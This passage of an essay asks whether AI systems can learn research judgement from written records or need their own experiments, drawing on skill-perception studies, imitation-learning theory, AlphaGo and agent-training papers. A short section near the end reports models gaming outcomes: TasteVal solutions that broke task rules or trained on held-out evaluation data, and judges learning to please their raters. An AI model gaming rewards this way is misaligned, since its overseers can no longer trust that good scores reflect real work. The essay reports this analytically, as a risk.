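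Aglioti and colleagues looked for a cause in a second experiment. They stimulated the part of each viewer's brain that controls movement and measured the response in the hand and forearm. When the clip stopped just as the ball left the shooter's hand, a muscle in the players' hands responded more strongly to shots that were going to miss. At that moment, the angle of the shooter's little finger was the only difference the researchers could measure between hits and misses. The other two groups showed no such effect. The players may have been detecting the error with the same system they use to shoot.

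The study can't prove that playing caused the difference, because people with an unusual eye for movement may be more likely to become professionals. The watchers were on average nine years older than the players. The coaches among them had once played too, so their results might mean that the skill fades or that they never had it.

Later experiments have found a smaller advantage. Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, tested 88 men and found that college and recreational players predicted shots better than non-athletes only once the ball was falling towards the basket. Those players weren't professionals, which may explain the difference. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* reviews studies in which players' advantage was limited to shots that went in, perhaps because players tend to predict success. That tendency can't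 explain Aglioti and colleagues' results, because half the shots in their study missed and the professionals were wrong less than 4% of the time.

### Watching builds confidence

Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, tested what watching does for people new to a skill. Participants watched a short video of someone performing the skill well, either once or 20 times. Some predicted how well they would do, and some then tried it once. In the darts experiment, different people made the predictions and the throws.

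| Task | Predicted score after 1 viewing | After 20 | Actual score after 1 viewing | After 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throwing a dart (0 to 100) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Doing the moonwalk (1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls (0 to 100) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Watching someone perform a skill 20 times raised every prediction people made about their own scores, but it didn't improve any of the actual scores. Kardas and O'Brien think repeated viewing shows people what the steps are, but not how the steps feel. In their last experiment, people who had watched a juggler became less confident in their own progress after just holding the pins.

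Language models are closer to readers than to these viewers, and reading had a different effect. People who had a minute with written instructions for pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes were hardly more confident that they could do it than people who had five seconds. The experiments also tested performance, but a viewer who can't moonwalk may still have become better at telling a good moonwalk from a bad one.

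In Wald (2020), people who had watched a skill performed successfully 20 times judged someone else's failed attempt more harshly than people who had watched it once. Trying the skill themselves reduced the effect. Wald considers the extra harshness unjustified, since watching doesn't improve performance. A referee who has read hundreds of polished articles but never collected data might be unfair to a modest research proposal for the same reason.

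### Knowing which experiment to run

One argument in the debate over how far AI could speed up science is that research judgement depends on experience, as moonwalking does, even though choosing an experiment doesn't require control over the body. On this view, research is exploration, in which people do things to find out how the world works, and research taste is a learned sense of which experiments will be informative.

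A study is informative if its result can change how likely a researcher thinks each explanation is. Suppose a researcher is studying why staff don't tell their manager bad news, and thinks it equally likely that they fear blame and that they assume the manager already knows. Counting how often staff keep quiet would leave the odds at 50–50 if both explanations predict the same count. The researcher could instead give staff an anonymous way to report problems. There might be an 80% chance that reports increase if fear is the cause, compared with 20% if staff think the manager knows. An increase would then raise the probability of fear from 50% to 80%, and no increase would lower it to 20%.

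The calculation is easy given the 80% and the 20%, but in a real project nobody supplies those numbers. A researcher who has set up anonymous channels before has some idea whether staff will believe the channel is anonymous, and so whether the experiment can work. A brilliant reasoner without that knowledge could plan for longer but would still have to try things to gain it.

On this view, research taste is specific to a field. Animals evolved a sense of fun that leads their young to practise moving and getting on with others, but nobody is born with a feel for which tests will reveal most about a new material. Some habits, such as keeping an open mind, carry over between fields, but researchers who change fields usually need time in the new one before they can contribute. Taste also goes out of date as a field moves away from the problems on which people learned it.

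An AI system could learn some taste from laboratory notes and interviews with experts. It would arguably learn less than the person who had the experience, because a description leaves out most of what that person saw and felt. People, too, usually learn more from trying research than from reading about it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues' results support part of this. Their models benefited most from records of earlier experiments in the same research setting, as one would expect if taste is specific to a field. But the benefit was large, so models can learn a good deal from written records.

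### Chefs and critics

The argument about exploration also separates two abilities that people call taste. A chef has to think of good recipes, while a critic only has to tell which ones are good. A critic can make up for many of a chef's failures. If one in ten of the chef's recipes is good and the critic is never wrong, the chef needs only 22 recipes for a 90% chance that the critic finds a good one.

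Recognising an answer is often easier than producing it. Kahneman and Klein mention a test in which people look for a word that goes with three others, such as "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people think of "sky" quickly, but everyone can see that it fits. Similarly, weaker chess players can appreciate a champion's move once somebody explains it.

In *But where does taste come from?*, the software developer Lemmer-Webber (2026) argues that taste in a practice has to come from doing it, including failing and having happy accidents. In Lemmer-Webber's view, famous exceptions such as the record producer Rick Rubin succeeded by choosing practitioners who had exceptional taste. But choosing them required judgement, so the example also shows that a person can recognise exceptional work without being able to make it.

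Livestock judges and grain inspectors, who are both on Shanteau's list of real experts, are perhaps better examples. Their jobs don't require them to have raised livestock or grown grain, but they have had a lot of practice at judging. The most useful practice for a critic may therefore be making judgements and finding out whether they were right.

A food critic tastes the dish before judging it, but an editor choosing between research plans may wait years for the results. Editors therefore make many choices and rarely find out whether they were right. An editor who had also run studies would at least have compared some of their own plans with the results.

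### More cases than one career can hold

Records can cover far more cases than any practitioner could see. If including a pilot study raised a project's chance of success from 50% to 60%, an ordinary statistical test would need nearly 400 projects with a pilot study and nearly 400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A researcher who finishes one project a year might see 40 in a career, while a funding body's files could contain thousands.

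A model of an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical formula to each clinician's verdicts, then tested both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate, although they had learned only from the clinicians. Unlike a person, who may judge the same case differently on different days, a formula is consistent. Reward models benefit similarly when they average out their raters' random mistakes.

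Formulas built on outcomes have also done well against professionals. A review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, found the formulas more accurate in 63 and less accurate in only 8. Kahneman and Klein think this advantage arises mainly where cues are weak, because people struggle to notice such cues or use them consistently. The cues for choosing research pitches are probably weak too.

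But a formula can use only what somebody has recorded. A model trained on the medical literature before the neonatal nurses were interviewed would have missed some of the cues they used, and might have interpreted others the wrong way round by relying on the signs of infection in adults.

### What a reader misses

A practitioner, or an AI system that runs its own experiments, can choose the next test, while a reader has only the comparisons that other people happened to make. Suppose the record shows that managers hear more bad news at firms with anonymous reporting. This comparison has the same flaw as the promotions pitch, and reading about more such firms won't remove it. But a researcher with access to one large firm can introduce anonymous reporting in half of its offices, chosen at random.

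Practitioners also suffer the consequences of their own errors. After one attempt at the moonwalk, 58% of the people who had watched the video 20 times thought they had done worse than they predicted, compared with 32% of those who had watched it once. Many of the frequent viewers had to try the move to learn that they had overestimated their ability. Kahneman and Klein observe that people in professions with clear feedback and direct consequences for error, such as engineers and weather forecasters, seem to know where their expertise ends. Reading about other people's mistakes teaches less, because the reader may not be inclined to make the same ones.

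Doing the work also reveals failures that nobody writes down. Most are too small for an article, and many are too small even for a notebook. A researcher studying whether staff pass bad news to their managers might first ask them, "Have you ever hidden a problem from your manager?" and find that nearly everyone says no. Asking how often their colleagues do it might get much franker answers. The published article would print the second question, and a reader could copy it without learning why the first one failed.

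## What changes when an AI system learns from its own attempts?

Records of research mostly show the situations that good researchers get into. A model that copies those records will make its own mistakes and end up in other situations. Suppose a model that learned to run studies from experienced researchers' logs has managers give their own staff a questionnaire about hidden bad news. Experienced researchers rarely do this, so the logs contain little about how to rescue the study afterwards, and the model's next decision is more likely to be wrong too.

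The theory of imitation learning puts a limit on the damage. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Suppose that a task has T steps, each step can cost at most 1, and a copied policy makes the wrong choice on a share ε of steps in situations the expert got into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

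cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

The copy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. In the worst case, that mistake spoils every later step, and there are at most T of those. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, T²ε is 100, so the bound doesn't rule out a policy that fails at every step.

The bound is much lower if ε is the policy's error rate in the situations it gets into itself:

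cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always repair the damage at the cost of a single step, u is 1, and the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 1. If nobody can repair it, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

These are upper limits, and the actual figures may be far lower. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which each prediction depends on the one before, so a mistake makes later predictions wrong until a second mistake reverses it. By their formula, a 1% error rate would produce about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

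Their own method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), aims for the lower bound by having the expert correct the copy's attempts:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat from step 2.

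Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A policy that copied a person's driving didn't improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show it how to recover from its own mistakes. The policy trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training, each with one lap of new data.

Copying can do better than the first bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the gap between the copy's performance and the expert's can grow in proportion to T, not T², when the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's action, as it is for language models. The proof also requires that one set of parameters covers every step, that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the model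 can represent the expert's policy. The racing policy was a simple linear formula applied to a tiny image, so it probably couldn't represent a person's steering. A large language model is more likely to meet that condition, but human experts don't always make the same choice in the same situation. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert's choices vary in this way, growth with T² can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable.

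Errors can build up when a model directs a whole project, because each decision affects what it has to judge next. This can't happen when an editor chooses between two pitches, because that choice is a single step.

### The choices that experts avoided

DAgger shows a policy what the expert would do in new situations, but the correction is still only the expert's opinion. Suppose experienced researchers ask staff to keep diaries only at firms where staff trust the management, and 80 of their 100 diary studies succeed. Diaries may be useless where staff distrust the management, or they may work just as well there and the researchers may have picked up a needless habit from their own supervisors. The records would look the same in either case because nobody has tried diaries at those firms.

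Another thousand studies by the same researchers wouldn't show whether they are right to advise against diaries at distrustful firms. Asking them to correct a model's plans wouldn't either, because they would give the same advice whether or not it was right. Inverse reinforcement learning could infer that they care about trust, but not whether their caution is justified. Running diary studies at some distrustful firms would provide evidence that is missing from the records.

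The same gap appears in ordinary computer tasks. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model that learns to book flights from demonstrations. Every demonstration ends in a successful booking, so none of them shows the model what happens when somebody fills in a form incorrectly.

### Learning to judge a Go position

The board game Go suits a comparison between learning from records and learning from attempts, because people have left large archives of games and a computer can play millions of new ones, each with a definite winner. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none.

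DeepMind first trained a network to predict people's moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network predicted the person's move correctly 57.0% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to repeat moves from games it won. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

AlphaGo had a second network that predicted the winner from a given position. This is close to evaluative judgement, since the network estimated how good a position was long before the game ended. DeepMind trained one version on human games and another on games that the improved network played against itself. The table shows the average squared difference between each version's predictions and the results.

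| Evaluator's training data | Error on the training positions | Error on new positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Self-play | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The first evaluator had largely memorised who won each game. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share a result, so 100 positions from the same game provide much less information than 100 positions from different games. At about 150 moves per game, 30 million positions come from only about 200,000 games. DeepMind could instead generate 30 million self-play games and take one position from each.

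The overfitting therefore had little to do with the players being human. DeepMind later trained a network on human games with almost no overfitting, with errors of 0.177 on the training positions and 0.185 on new ones. That network was trained to predict both moves and winners, with little weight on the winners. Self-play had the practical advantage of supplying as many separate games as the evaluator needed.

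The finished program used both sources. To choose a move, it looked ahead through many continuations, using one network to suggest moves and the evaluator to judge the resulting positions. The network that imitated people was better at suggesting moves than its self-trained copy, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The evaluator, however, learned better from the stronger network's games than from the imitator's.

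### A better player that predicts people less well

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and began with random moves. At each turn, its network guided a search through possible continuations, and the search usually found a better move than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, which made the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days.

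DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games, and compared the two on games between professionals.

| | Trained on human games | Trained on self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picked the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

(One sentence in the manuscript says that the human-trained network predicted winners better, but the table of results gives these figures.)

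AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, was beating the player trained on human games within 24 hours of training. A benchmark that scored players by how often they agreed with professionals would have ranked the human-trained player higher. It would have penalised AlphaGo Zero for departing from human play, including in corner sequences where it came to prefer previously unknown variations.

The second row is more striking, because the self-taught network judged positions from professional games better even though it had not been trained on any human games. The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because the human-trained network had learned from amateurs' games. Its training also gave little weight to predicting winners, which prevented overfitting but may have made those predictions worse. A network trained on millions of professional games might have done better, but that many don't exist.

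### The argument for an era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI in general should follow a similar path. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They believe models have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data good enough to improve them. That data also can't include theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered yet. An AI system that learns from its own actions can keep producing new data, and the data becomes more useful as the system improves.

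AlphaProof, an AI system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written. It then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton argue that training on "human prejudgement", in which people rate an action without seeing its consequences, usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on a system, because it can't discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. An expert who rates a cake recipe without baking it is predicting the result, whereas someone who eats the cake can report whether it was good. Both judgements come from people, but Silver and Sutton call only the second a grounded reward. A system trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might have treated every physical problem in Newtonian terms, and more reasoning of the same kind wouldn't have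 led it beyond them, whereas people got further by running experiments.

Human ratings limit an AI judge less than this argument suggests, because training can average out raters' random mistakes. But the argument is convincing for mistakes that raters share, such as undervaluing studies of why staff hide bad news. A judge that sees how useful those studies turned out to be could learn to value them.

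Both men have since started companies based on this idea. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence aims to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, with no pretraining, according to Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of its investors. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from experience, according to Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

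### Trying the alternatives

Many of the tasks that language models do don't end in a clear win or loss. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from its own attempts without any score. They started from experts' demonstrations of tasks such as shopping online and planning trips. At each step, the model proposed several actions that the expert hadn't taken. The researchers carried these out and recorded the results, such as an error message or a new web page.

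The model learned from these results in two ways. In the first, it learned to predict what each action would lead to, then learned to copy the expert as usual. In the second, it compared the result of the expert's action with that of an alternative, wrote an explanation of why the expert's was better, and trained on the explanation together with the expert's action. For example, a shopper wants a shirt for under $20, and the expert clicks on a blue one for $15. The model tries a red one and finds that it costs $30, so its explanation mentions the budget. A model that only copied the click might have learned to prefer blue.

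Zhang and colleagues tested three small models in eight environments, and both methods beat plain copying in all 24 combinations. These are some of the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

| Task | Copying only | Predicting results, then copying | Explaining and copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household tasks in a text-based world | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Simulated science experiments | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
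| Travel planning | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Online shopping | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Tasks on a range of websites | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The trials also reduced the need for demonstrations. To beat a model that copied all the demonstrations, a model that also learned from its own trials needed only an eighth of them on the shopping task and half on household tasks. The gains were sometimes larger in unfamiliar settings. On household tasks outside the training range, predicting results raised Llama's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%.

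Seeing what the alternative actions led to seems to have been important. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model only to prefer each expert action over its alternative. It reached 53.1% on shopping, and training became unstable and soon collapsed. When a model instead wrote explanations for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success rate fell to 25.0%, far below that of plain copying. Zhang and colleagues blame explanations that may have contained invented facts. A developer who asks a model to explain an editor's past decisions, without evidence of what the other options would have led to, could run into the same problem.

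But a model trained this way can't learn that an expert was wrong, because it always has to explain why the expert's action was better, even when the alternative would have worked just as well. It learns about the consequences of actions from the trials, but its standard for which consequences are good still comes from the demonstrations.

### Letting the outcome choose the label

In taste-bench, outcomes instead decide which side of a fork is better. Pan and colleagues also used its software forks to train a model. Many of these forks compare two attempts at the same task, usually by the same agent, that diverged partly by chance.

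An AI agent can start the same project twice and make a different decision in the middle, and its logs then show what followed from each choice. This resembles a small randomised experiment, which human records rarely contain because a researcher usually can't repeat a project this way. With only one attempt at each choice, the difference in results may still come from how well the agent carried out the later work, although Pan and colleagues' filters were meant to remove such cases.

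Training improved the model's choices on new tasks, but its accuracy there was 62.4% (averaged over the two orders of the options), compared with 92.9% on the forks it had trained on. It had therefore learned something general but also memorised a good deal. Each version of the model trained on only about 195 forks. The successes and failures came from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents, so the model was still learning from a record, though one that included failed alternatives. A model trained on its own failed attempts would see more of the mistakes it is likely to make.

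### When outcomes are slow, missing or misleading

AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second during its three days of training, but a study of whether people who work from home wait longer for promotion could take years to produce one result. Silver and Sutton give the example of new drugs, which still need lengthy trials, and suggest such delays may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. TasteVal's loop of experiments works partly because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback.

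A single outcome may also be weak evidence of whether a decision was good. Suppose a well-chosen pitch has a 60% chance of leading to a useful study and a badly chosen one has a 50% chance. If an editor initially thinks a choice is equally likely to have been good or bad, one success should raise the probability that it was good from 50% to only 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

A government may get only one attempt at a policy. If it raises the retirement age, it can't see what would have happened otherwise. It can sometimes try a policy in some regions first, but many decisions, such as whether to sign a treaty, don't allow that. Writing has many outcomes, such as sales and readers' reactions, but it isn't clear which of them a model could use to learn whether a novel is good.

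A measurable outcome can also be the wrong one to reward. If a developer rewards a judge for choosing pitches whose studies finish on time, the judge will learn to favour short surveys over studies that follow people for years. More experience will strengthen this preference and make the judge worse, because finishing on time is a poor proxy for what the editor wants.

Models also find ways to produce a good outcome without doing the work. Jaffe and Sherburn checked TasteVal for this and discarded solutions that got their scores by breaking the task's rules. A third of these had trained on data meant only for checking progress. None of the final solutions from the newest frontier models broke the rules. But a model that learns from its own attempts without such checks could learn to cheat, just as one that learns from a judge can learn to please the judge.

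Silver and Sutton list profit and likes among possible grounded rewards, which shows that a grounded reward can still be a poor guide. They propose using users' feedback to continually adjust which signals count. For instance, if an assistant increased its user's step count but reduced their sleep, the user could complain and the reward would change. They acknowledge that this offers no guarantee. The approach also depends on people noticing the harm, which is easier with lost sleep than with a research field that has slowly become less ambitious.

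### Starting from records and correcting by trial

Most systems that learn from attempts begin with records, because a system that starts without them may fail too often to learn anything. Before seeing any demonstrations, one of Zhang and colleagues' models, Qwen2.5-7B, completed 0.8% of the shopping tasks. If every task were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would include a success only about 6% of the time. Under GRPO, the model would learn nothing from the other 94% of groups, in which every attempt fails. After copying demonstrations, the model succeeded 51.6% of the time, so by the same calculation about 99% of groups would contain both successes and failures.

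Zhang and colleagues trained models with GRPO in three environments. Models trained without demonstrations did worst and were unstable during training, while those that had both copied experts and tried alternatives finished highest. Go is different because even a game between two random players has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first games.

Starting from records may also limit how good a system eventually becomes. AlphaGo Master used almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero but learned from human games first, and it lost a match against AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. But Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the human games may not have been the cause.

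For a judge that estimates how likely a study is to succeed, a simple formula shows how the two sources can combine. Let p be the success rate that the records suggest, and let m be the number of trials that the records are worth. After n new trials with s successes, the estimate is

(m × p + s) / (m + n)

In the earlier example of publication bias, journals made diary studies appear to work 90% of the time when the true rate was 10%. The table shows how quickly new trials would correct the estimate of a judge that started at 90%, if one trial in ten succeeded.

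| New trials | Estimate if the records count as 10 trials | Estimate if they count as 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 50% | 83% |
| 100 | 17% | 50% |

A developer who gives the records too much weight will need many more failures to discover the mistake. With too little weight, a few unlucky results will outweigh records that were right. The best weight depends on how the records were produced. A complete list of studies from a funding body deserves more weight than the same number of published articles.

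When outcomes arrive too slowly, experts can still correct the model's own choices, as in DAgger. An editor could review the pitches the model has selected and the plans it has drafted, instead of only supplying old decisions. This corrects mistakes the editor can recognise, and the few outcomes that do arrive can then help check both the editor's judgement and the model's.

Trials can correct a judge only about things that somebody tries, a limitation the formula above doesn't show. If the judge initially overrates diary studies, the editor will accept some, and their failure can correct it. But if it underrates studies of why staff hide bad news, the editor will accept none, and no result will ever contradict it. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem by mixing random noise into its move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that it might try any legal move. An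 editor could similarly reserve one place in ten for a pitch drawn at random from those the judge had rejected. Most of those places would be wasted if the judge were right, and it would take years of results to show that it was wrong.
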